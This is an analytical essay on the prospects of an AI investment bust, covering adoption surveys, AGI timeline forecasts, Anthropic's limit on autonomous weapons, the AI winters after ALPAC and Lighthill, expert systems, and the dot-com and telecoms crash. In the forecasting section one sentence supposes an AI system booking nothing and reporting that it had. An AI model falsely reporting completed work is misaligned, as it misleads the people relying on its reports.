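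The postponement also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow institutions. The European Commission proposed it partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The postponement gives companies more time, but those that want clear standards before they invest have to wait longer.

### Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons

Some limits on high-stakes use come from the developers. The US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. In a statement published on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved, because he considered today's leading AI systems too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence, and had offered to work with the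 department to make the systems more reliable.

Amodei's judgement carries some weight because his company stood to lose business by it. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. But one developer's refusal restricts only its own customers, and the military can look for another supplier. The statement also gave no date for when AI might become reliable enough.

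Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission for a theory of high-stakes use, since *AI 2027* counts the military among the most important adopters. In this dispute, at least, the customer wanted fewer limits than the developer would accept.

### What adoption surveys count

Estimates of how far AI has spread differ greatly depending on whether they count users or hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, according to a study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Most used it so rarely that it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

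The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their business functions in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in about 2031. But the survey counts a small restaurant and a large bank as one business each, and a business can answer yes after using a chatbot once.

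Large companies have gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published on 25 August, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Neither figure measures how many companies let an agent act without a person checking each case.

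AI can increase programmers' activity much more than their finished output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Leon Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to choose what to build, test it and decide when it's ready, and demand for new software is limited. AI may also have improved the software's quality, which releases and downloads don't measure.

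These results support the claim that faster work on one task moves the delay to the next. Their implications for AI companies' revenue are less clear. AI companies charge for use, so they can earn more when programmers generate nearly three times as much code, even if little of it reaches the people the software is for. But the businesses paying for AI could cut back if their own profits still haven't risen after years.

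### What the forecasts put a date on

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match people, partly because they are predicting different events. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, gave a median estimate of about 20 years for AI to automate all work that people can do remotely. He started by valuing that work at about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, where about 60% of national income goes to labour and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. He multiplied this by four to cover the whole world, which gives about $30 trillion, then reduced it to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs.

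Erdil then asked when AI revenue might reach $20 trillion, using Nvidia's revenue as a guide. At its average growth rate, Nvidia would get there in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow as the industry got larger, so his median was 20 years, although he put the chance of full automation within ten years at about 30%.

Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled again in the year to July 2026, so the slowdown had not yet begun. But the figure measures what companies spend on AI rather than the work AI does for them, and in a bubble it would rise even if customers gained very little.

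Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on automated driving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about a decade away. He uses AGI to mean roughly AI that could do a human employee's job. He bases this estimate partly on automated driving, where each further "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) took about as much work as the last.

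The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, lower than the date alone suggests. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

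Forecasts can also move by years within months. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Wiblin thinks people became more pessimistic partly because training AI on mathematics and code hadn't made it good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the recent gains also seemed to come from giving models longer to think, which costs more every time someone uses them. He wasn't confident in this explanation. By July 2026, the Metaculus date had moved earlier, to October 2032.

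Anthropic's forecasts are about AI's ability to do long tasks and research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company says AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks in 2027 if the current trend holds. A month earlier, its co-founder Jack Clark gave odds on AI building its own successor without human involvement, The Decoder reported.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, both sides of the debate over whether AI is a "normal" technology agreed that it might still be unusable in "high-assurance settings" in 2029, even if it beats experts on most existing tests. They wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but an AI system might send the customer to London, or book nothing and report that it had.

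| Forecast | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil, 2025 | AI automates all remote work | About 2045 |
| Andrej Karpathy | AI can do the job of a human employee | About a decade away, so roughly the mid-2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
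| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Three authors of *AI 2027*, November 2025 | AI does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
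| Authors of *AI 2027*, November 2025 | Developers fix the errors that keep AI out of high-assurance settings | Plausibly by 2030, probably by 2035 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, November 2025 | The same | Probably much later |

Most of these forecasts give dates for what AI will be able to do. Only the last two are directly about whether it will be reliable enough for high-stakes work, and neither covers when hospitals, courts or insurers will let it act alone. In medicine, a trial as long as MASAI may only begin once a capable system exists.

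*AI 2027* includes reliability in its definition of strong AGI, so its dates are more relevant to high-stakes work than most other forecasts. Its forecasters' medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 at publication, and they have since pushed those dates back. Even they think nobody should give AI autonomous control of critical systems until there is rigorous evidence that it is safe.

If they are right about reliability, AI could become fit for high-stakes work just when it is hardest to fund. Wiblin expects 2028 to 2032 to be decisive, because AI developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff at the current rate for much longer. By 2032, training a single model might cost $1 trillion or more. Investors would have to decide whether to pay for it while many of the most valuable uses were still in trials or waiting for approval.

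## The AI funding collapses of the 1970s and the late 1980s

Funders have lost patience with AI before. In the 1960s and 1970s most of the money came from governments, especially the American military, so a few officials could end a line of research. In the 1980s private companies also spent heavily, and many stopped once they learned how much AI systems cost to maintain.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

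Machine translation lost its funding first. During the Cold War the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid researchers to make computers translate Russian scientific papers. In 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee published its findings in *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966).

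ALPAC judged machine translation by its practical benefits and found little need for it. About 500 translators had registered with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

The committee also cited tests comparing how well people read the Air Force's machine translations and human translations of the same documents. For some tests, an editor had first corrected the machine's output.

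| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Georgetown University's machine translation project tried to produce usable translations in 1962, after eight years of work. Correcting the computer's output improved it, but the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

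Some of ALPAC's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion. The committee printed recent machine translations of an article on space biology next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this a major flaw, because the 1954 program handled only a small set of prepared sentences, while the later programs had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. The comparison therefore can't show that the technology had got worse, though it does show how much better a system can look in a demonstration than on unprepared text.

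ALPAC also calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, assuming that people took twice as long to read uncorrected machine output. If people were only 21% slower, as in the tests above, and nothing else changed, machine translation would have stayed cheaper up to roughly 75 to 95 readers, though those readers would also have understood less.

Machine translation had received little government money, about $1 million to $2 million a year. ALPAC estimated that the government spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate, because ALPAC's total included research abroad, linguistics that had little to do with translation, and military grants that partly paid for computer equipment.

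According to Hutchins, substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, though the committee had not asked for that. Scientists who reviewed its report feared it would end support for all computer research on language, so Pierce added a request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, more than machine translation had received on average.

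People also blame the ALPAC report for some cuts that came before it. Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued after the report, until 1972 and 1975 respectively. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes a revival in the 1980s based on new approaches.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research when it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside AI, to review the field. He finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year alongside other scientists' comments in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

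Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as recognising printed letters or speech. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called building robots, included programs that stacked blocks or played games. Researchers justified it mainly by what it might contribute to the other two. He found respectable though disappointing progress in A and C, and much less in B, so he doubted that AI was a single field.

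Lighthill blamed many of the failures on what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten possible moves at each step of a problem has to consider 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead, and 10 billion to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only three steps further. Programs could avoid this by using human knowledge to ignore hopeless moves, but then each one worked only on the kind of problem its designers had studied. His best example of success was Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements and contained a great deal of detailed chemistry.

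He also compared AI with ordinary engineering. A British company had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft that outperformed human pilots. The regulator required convincing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million before certifying it. So by 1972 a regulator had already approved a machine for high-stakes work, and the machine used none of the methods AI researchers were developing.

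The council may have had a good idea of what Lighthill would conclude. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave the apparently independent review a preliminary steer. The University of Edinburgh, the main British centre for AI, was pressing for an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that the council was worried about costs. Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh laboratory, complained for years that Lighthill, who had billed the council for 39 days, was unqualified and had worked too quickly.

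That didn't make his criticisms wrong. Computers in 1972 could not recognise ordinary speech or handwriting, yet some researchers were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence might be possible in the 1980s. But a funder that already wants to save money can use a fair technical criticism to justify a larger cut than the criticism supports.

An overview published with a later edition of the work by Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale, including at Edinburgh. The next major push came after a meeting in September 1982, when AI became part of the government's Alvey programme for computing.

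### Whether there was a first AI winter

DARPA, then called ARPA, was the main funder in the United States. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. It didn't require formal competition or specific results. In 1973, Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose, because many politicians thought the military had gained too much influence over universities during the Vietnam War. DARPA then attached more conditions to its AI grants. The law applied to every field, so it would have affected AI even if the research had been going well.

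The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that these events amounted to a winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the familiar story describes a few famous laboratories, whose members gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, while AI grew at many other universities. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report appeared, to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year during the supposed worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

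Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, compared with the ten or so who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956.

These figures show that people didn't abandon AI, but they don't measure funding. Joining a society costs a researcher very little, and a laboratory can lose a large contract in the same year that hundreds of students take up the subject. Book counts are even weaker evidence of funding, because they include books attacking AI. Haigh gives no annual spending figures to show whether growth at other universities made up for losses at the top ones.

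Judging by funding, Britain probably had an AI winter after 1973, and machine translation in the United States certainly had one after 1966. No one has proven that worldwide AI funding fell by 50% or more during the 1970s. Even if it did, that would not have been an economic AI winter, because AI had hardly any customers and its funding depended on whether officials still believed in it and were still allowed to fund it.

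Haigh thinks this dependence made the field fragile. Researchers needed expensive computers, had nothing to sell and relied on a few sponsors, so they had to keep promising spectacular results. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that machines would be technically capable of any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

### How an expert system works

By 1985, the deadline for Simon's prediction, companies were spending heavily on AI. Most of the money went into expert systems, programs designed to reproduce a specialist's judgement in one narrow subject. Their developers had accepted Lighthill's point about Dendral, that a program needs detailed knowledge of its subject.

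An expert system consists mainly of a set of rules and an inference engine. Each rule states what to conclude or do when certain conditions hold. In a program that plans computer orders, one rule might be "if the order includes a disk drive, add a controller for it", and another "if the cabinet has no room for the controller, add a second cabinet". The inference engine is a general program that decides which rules apply and in what order.

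The engine can work in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts, applies every rule that fits, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing changes. The disk drive requires a controller, and the controller may require a new cabinet. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and looks for facts that would establish it.

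People called knowledge engineers interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that had caused it and asked the specialist what was missing. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led much of this work, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

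Because the rules and the engine were separate, a company could sell the engine alone. Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and kept the rest as a "shell" that others could fill with rules about another subject.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The most famous commercial expert system was XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could order DEC's VAX computers in many combinations, and XCON worked out which parts each machine needed and how they fitted together. Its first version used 480 rules. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, almost every textbook credited XCON with cutting months from delivery times. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million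 a year.

That figure came from DEC, which had reason to advertise its success. The task also suited an expert system unusually well. DEC knew exactly what the parts were and how they could be connected, the same kind of decision came up with every order, and a wrong configuration usually cost money rather than endangering lives.

Other companies wanted similar savings. Commercial investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985, or roughly $3 billion in today's money, according to estimates in *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a paper for the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. One founder recalled that new expert-system companies seemed to appear every week.

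The first serious difficulty was upkeep. An expert system can't learn, so people have to change its rules whenever the world changes, such as when a computer maker brings out a new model. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year, DEC spent about $9 million a year on them, and still came out well ahead if its own claim was right. A company that hoped to save $4 million could not have paid for even half such a team out of its savings. Haigh notes that companies had bought software to replace scarce experts and then had to hire scarce experts to maintain it.

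The systems were also brittle, failing suddenly when a case went beyond their rules. A person can handle an unfamiliar case by using common sense or asking someone. An expert system had no common sense and handled missing or uncertain information badly, so its answers in unfamiliar cases were, in Senator's words, "unreliable at best". This would have mattered most in high-stakes work, where an unusual case can be the most dangerous.

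Even a system that worked might save its users little work. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed correctly hardly made doctors more productive. Radiologists had much the same experience with AI in the 2010s.

Companies that sold shells also had the problem that customers wanted a finished product for their own industry. A shell contained no knowledge, and collecting the knowledge was most of the cost of an expert system.

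Haigh compares these companies with those that sold relational databases, which came out of similar university and industrial laboratories at about the same time. Relational databases also began as a bold idea, and people disagreed about whether they were practical, but Oracle and others turned them into something nearly every large company needed. So the trouble with expert systems was more than the usual difficulty of selling university research.

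### Lisp machines

Many expert systems ran on special computers called Lisp machines. Researchers wrote most AI programs in the language Lisp, which ordinary computers ran slowly, so companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated, which both came out of MIT, built expensive workstations with processors designed for it. Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold Lisp machines.

Sun and Apollo made general-purpose workstations that cost far less than Lisp machines. They sold to engineers, scientists and businesses, so they could spread the cost of each new design over many more customers. Their machines improved faster and eventually ran AI programs well enough. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, the traditional start date of the second AI winter.

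The market for Lisp machines could collapse even if customers stayed interested in AI, because they could move their expert systems to cheaper computers. Intellicorp's KEE, one of the leading expert-system shells, did move to personal computers. This hurt investors in Lisp machines as much as a loss of interest in AI would have.

### Japan, DARPA and Strategic Computing

Governments had helped to start the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national programme to build computers that could reason and use ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for the United States to respond with something like a space shuttle programme for expert systems. He warned that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain's Alvey programme and the European research programme ESPRIT began around the same time.

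DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The agency promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster, and it also funded the development of faster computers.

Work on speech recognition went well, but most of the other work disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle. DARPA's leaders later moved computer research money to high-performance numerical computing. Carnegie Mellon continued some of the vehicle work in its Navlab project, which later developments built on, and DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles with its desert race in 2004.

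The Fifth Generation project ran until 1992. It trained many researchers but never gave Japan the lead in computing that Feigenbaum had feared, so the threat that had justified much of the American spending disappeared too.

### The warning of 1984

AI researchers had anticipated some of this. In 1984, a panel at the AAAI's annual meeting, which was starting to feel like a trade show, discussed "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

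McDermott was right about the vehicles and about researchers renaming their work. Senator recalls that they began to write "decision support" or "machine intelligence" in their proposals. But Japan funded its project until its scheduled end, and the companies failed more gradually than McDermott had imagined. The British company Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998. Inference Corporation, another leading firm, was sold in 1999, and Teknowledge lasted into the 2000s.

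The panel shows that people inside a boom can identify its weak points, but it is a less useful guide to timing. Someone who sold every AI investment in 1984 would have been about three years early. People also remember this warning because it came true.

### How long the second winter lasted

Haigh calls the second winter a two-decade slump, though it is traditionally said to have ended in 1993. References to artificial intelligence in English-language books peaked in the late 1980s and had fallen by more than two-thirds by 2010. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010.

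Those book counts are hard to interpret because a project that drops the words "artificial intelligence" disappears from them even if its budget stays the same. During those years researchers developed machine learning, data mining and web search, mostly under other names. Neural network research, which had revived in the 1980s, continued under the names machine learning and pattern recognition and led to deep learning. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

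Expert systems didn't vanish either. From 1989 a separate AAAI conference accepted only papers about AI applications that were already in use. Senator counted the titles containing "expert" and those containing "knowledge", and the two counts total 12 of 30 in 1989, 11 of 16 in 1993 and 4 of 17 in 1995. The numbers are small, and a title containing both words would be counted twice. Still, companies seem to have kept deploying such systems for years after investors lost interest. Oracle and other database makers also built the kind of rules expert systems used into their products, where few people thought of them as AI.

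The slump may have helped some researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh summarizes a later article's argument that AI became more varied because a loss of faith in the dominant approach made room for new ideas. This benefit is easier to see in the ideas that survived than in any that researchers dropped for lack of money.

The collapse of the late 1980s was much closer to an economic AI winter than that of the 1970s. Companies had spent their own money on products, and for most of them the savings didn't cover the cost of building and maintaining the systems. But the method had also reached its technical limits, so the causes weren't purely economic.

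### Senator's comparison with language models

Senator compares that boom with the present one. In both, a single technique came to dominate research and attract most of the commercial interest, and working applications lagged behind research papers. He also regards language models as another way to store knowledge in a computer. His main contrasts are these:

| | Expert systems | Language models |
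|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Interviews with specialists | Text from the internet |
| Quality of knowledge | Narrow, but chosen with care | Very broad, but nobody has checked it all |
| Whether people can inspect it | Yes, rule by rule | Hardly, because it is spread across a vast number of numerical weights |
| Special hardware | Lisp machines, made in small numbers and sold mostly to research laboratories | Chips from some of the world's richest companies, used alongside ordinary computers |
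| Investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024 |
| AAAI conference papers with the technique in the title | 8 in 1980 | 264 in 2025 |

Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 investment figure is about 85 times the 1985 figure, although the two may not measure the same things.

The difference in the first row weakens the comparison most. Expert systems were expensive because people had to write and update every rule. Language models learn from text, so a company can use one in a new field without anyone first interviewing a specialist. Language model developers also sell a product that already contains knowledge, unlike the companies that sold expert-system shells with no knowledge in them.

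Language models resemble expert systems more closely in reliability. A language model can handle a far wider range of cases than any expert system could, but it too can fail unexpectedly on an unusual one, and the cause is harder to find. DEC's engineers could trace a mistake to a particular rule and correct it. A bank that finds a mistake in a language model's loan decision can change the model's instructions or add a check, but it has no single rule to correct. The money companies once spent on maintaining expert systems could therefore go to checking language models' work instead.

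Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up and companies close their trials, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology does well, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did after the trouble that followed the hype of the late 1990s.

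He thinks, and hopes, that a slow deflation is far more likely than either extreme, but he gives no probabilities and bases this view mainly on one earlier boom. He wrote shortly after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Since then, the time horizon of the best models on METR's tests has grown from about three hours to about a working week. That makes disappointment with the technology less likely than it looked then, but it doesn't show that customers will pay enough to cover the spending.

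Senator also describes a danger that neither earlier collapse involved. Because AI companies are racing each other, they might release systems for serious uses before anyone understands the risks. If this caused a disaster with a great loss of life or money, he expects governments would impose heavy regulation and funding would dry up for both products and research. Cruise experienced something similar on a small scale after a single crash. In Senator's scenario, funding would collapse because people trusted AI with high-stakes work too early, whereas sceptics usually expect it to collapse because that trust comes too late.

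## The dot-com and telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

In the late 1990s, investors put far more money into the internet than companies had put into expert systems. They were right that the internet would change the economy, but many lost nearly everything. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

Two bubbles burst between 2000 and 2002, one in companies that sold goods or services over the internet and the other in the telecoms companies that built the networks it ran on.

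### Shares for the websites, debt for the networks

Many internet companies went public with hardly any revenue. TheGlobe.com, which two students had founded with $15,000, rose 606% on its first day of trading. Pets.com spent $300 million in 268 days and then failed (Smith, 2025, *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*). Such companies covered their losses largely by selling shares, so they lost that funding when share prices fell.

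Some also borrowed. *Financing of Publicly-Traded “New Economy” Firms in the United States* (2001), by the Federal Reserve economist Rochelle Antoniewicz, covers 35 internet companies, including Amazon, eBay and Yahoo. Antoniewicz found that in 1999 and early 2000 they raised about twice as much from bonds as from public share sales. Amazon and the internet provider PSINet skewed that result, and it leaves out private investments.

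The telecoms carriers, which ran the networks, borrowed far more. The figures below add together Antoniewicz's totals for carriers with strong and weak credit ratings.

| | 35 internet companies | American telecoms carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Capex in 1995 | $0.1 billion | $47 billion |
| Capex in 2000 | $4 billion | $116 billion |
| Debt at the end of 1995 | $0.2 billion | $155 billion |
| Debt at the end of 2000 | $13 billion | $380 billion |

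Unlike payments to shareholders, interest on bonds is due on fixed dates, even if customers are slow to arrive. The weaker carriers were losing money on their operations even before the cost of new cable. In April 2001 Antoniewicz calculated that, in the worst case, they would run out of cash in about two quarters.

Data centres have more in common with the carriers' networks than with Pets.com. Their builders have to spend billions before the first customer pays, and can't recover the money if they overestimate demand. CoreWeave and similar debt-funded companies, known as neoclouds, resemble the weaker carriers. The hyperscalers are closer to the strongest carriers, which were profitable and spent about 14.5% of their operating cash flow on interest in 2000.

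Unlike the AI boom, the telecoms boom also came partly from changes in federal regulation, which let new companies compete with the old telephone monopolies. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the boom and bust make sense only in light of both those changes and the new technology.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Carriers built so much because they expected internet traffic to grow extremely fast. UUNET, the internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the estimate in April 1998, according to a discussion among network engineers in Mauch (2010). In late 2000 the head of the fibre company Level 3 was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months, and that fibre supply therefore couldn't keep up.

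If traffic doubles every 100 days, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(365/100) = 2^3.65 ≈ 12.5.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, found that traffic was only about doubling each year. A carrier that planned for UUNET's rate would have had about six times the capacity it needed after one year. It would have expected traffic to grow nearly 25,000-fold over four years, instead of 16-fold.

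In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko showed that the faster rate could not have lasted. The main American internet network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If that traffic had doubled every three months for six years, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Even if 500 million people had been online, each would have been using 1.5 million bits per second day and night. Most people had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

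Odlyzko also had measurements showing that traffic from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of its congested link in December 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time and then returned to its usual growth rate. This was evidence against the popular belief that demand would expand to fill whatever capacity the carriers built.

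*Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimated that total US traffic grew from between 2,500 and 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 to between 80,000 and 140,000 at the end of 2002, doubling about once a year. At UUNET's rate, it would have grown more than 300,000-fold over the same period. The ranges are wide because most providers kept their traffic secret. The consultants RHK thought traffic was tripling each year, which was still far slower than UUNET's rate.

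The claim had once been roughly true. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) found in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, after the first easy-to-use web browsers appeared. In 1997 traffic went back to doubling each year, but forecasters kept using the faster rate.

They also applied it to the whole network, although the internet made up only 10% of American long-distance capacity at the end of 1997. Private data lines made up 45% and grew by 40% a year, while telephone calls made up the other 45% and grew by 10%. If those rates had held for four years, total demand would have grown by a factor of

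0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0.

Odlyzko estimates that actual growth over those four years was also about fourfold, so anyone with the 1997 figures could have made a good forecast with simple arithmetic.

Many engineers at large internet providers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. Odlyzko (2010), summarizing their recollections, reports that some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, while others found the claim useful because requests for bigger budgets get little scrutiny when demand seems to be growing fast. Listed companies must publish their revenue and spending, so AI investors have somewhat better information, but they still depend on the industry's own forecasts of demand.

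### How the fibre glut arose

From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, carriers increased the length of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold. Over the same period, equipment makers learned to send many more colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own signal. According to Odlyzko, this raised the capacity of each fibre about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold.

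Better equipment contributed much more to the glut than extra cable did. It also hurt the companies that built first, because each new competitor could send data more cheaply and charge less. By 2002 about 16 advanced networks crossed the United States, three times as many as two years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002). The upfront price of a connection from New York to London that carried 155 million bits per second fell 97.5%, from about $14 million in 1997 to $350,000 in April 2002.

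Estimates of how much fibre was in use were all low. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the share at 5% in 2001, and Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) cites an estimate by the bank Merrill Lynch of less than 9%. Ten of the largest American networks had about 40 fibres in service in 2000 and another 570 in reserve.

Some analysts thought these figures exaggerated the waste. Digging a trench is expensive, so a carrier that expects to grow will put in spare fibres while the street is open. Data networks also need spare capacity to respond quickly at busy moments. *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (Odlyzko, 2003) found that internet backbones normally ran at 10% to 15% of capacity. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concluded that American carriers had swapped and leased too much capacity among themselves, but had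 not built too many physical networks.

In September 2001 the consultants TeleChoice called the glut largely a myth. They reported that 63% of the main routes between large American cities were at or near capacity, according to eWeek's *Study*. But they had studied the equipment already in service, and carriers could add more to the unused fibres without digging. TeleChoice also depended on the carriers' cooperation. The 97.5% fall in prices is better evidence than either set of percentages, because companies that are short of capacity don't usually cut prices that much.

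A shortage of fast home internet connections also held back demand for fibre. Fewer than 10% of American homes had one in 2002, so most people couldn't watch films online or download much music, however much fibre ran between cities. AI companies could face a similar problem if they build enough data centres but hospitals and banks still won't let AI act alone.

Many carriers could no longer pay the interest on their debts. Telecoms companies defaulted on $0.4 billion of high-risk bonds in 1998 and $5.8 billion in 2000. Global Crossing, which had raised $750 million in 70 days for its first Atlantic cable, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, a month after it admitted booking $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investment. The fraud had made WorldCom look profitable while its business weakened.

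### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Chi Onwurah, a British Member of Parliament who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, worked as an engineer for a telecoms supplier that failed in the bust. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* (November 2026), she recalls that the company made boxes to increase the capacity of fast internet connections and often provided the money for customers to buy them, a practice called vendor financing. The company told investors that in a gold rush it is safer to sell shovels than to look for gold, but a supplier that lends to its customers loses money when they can't repay.

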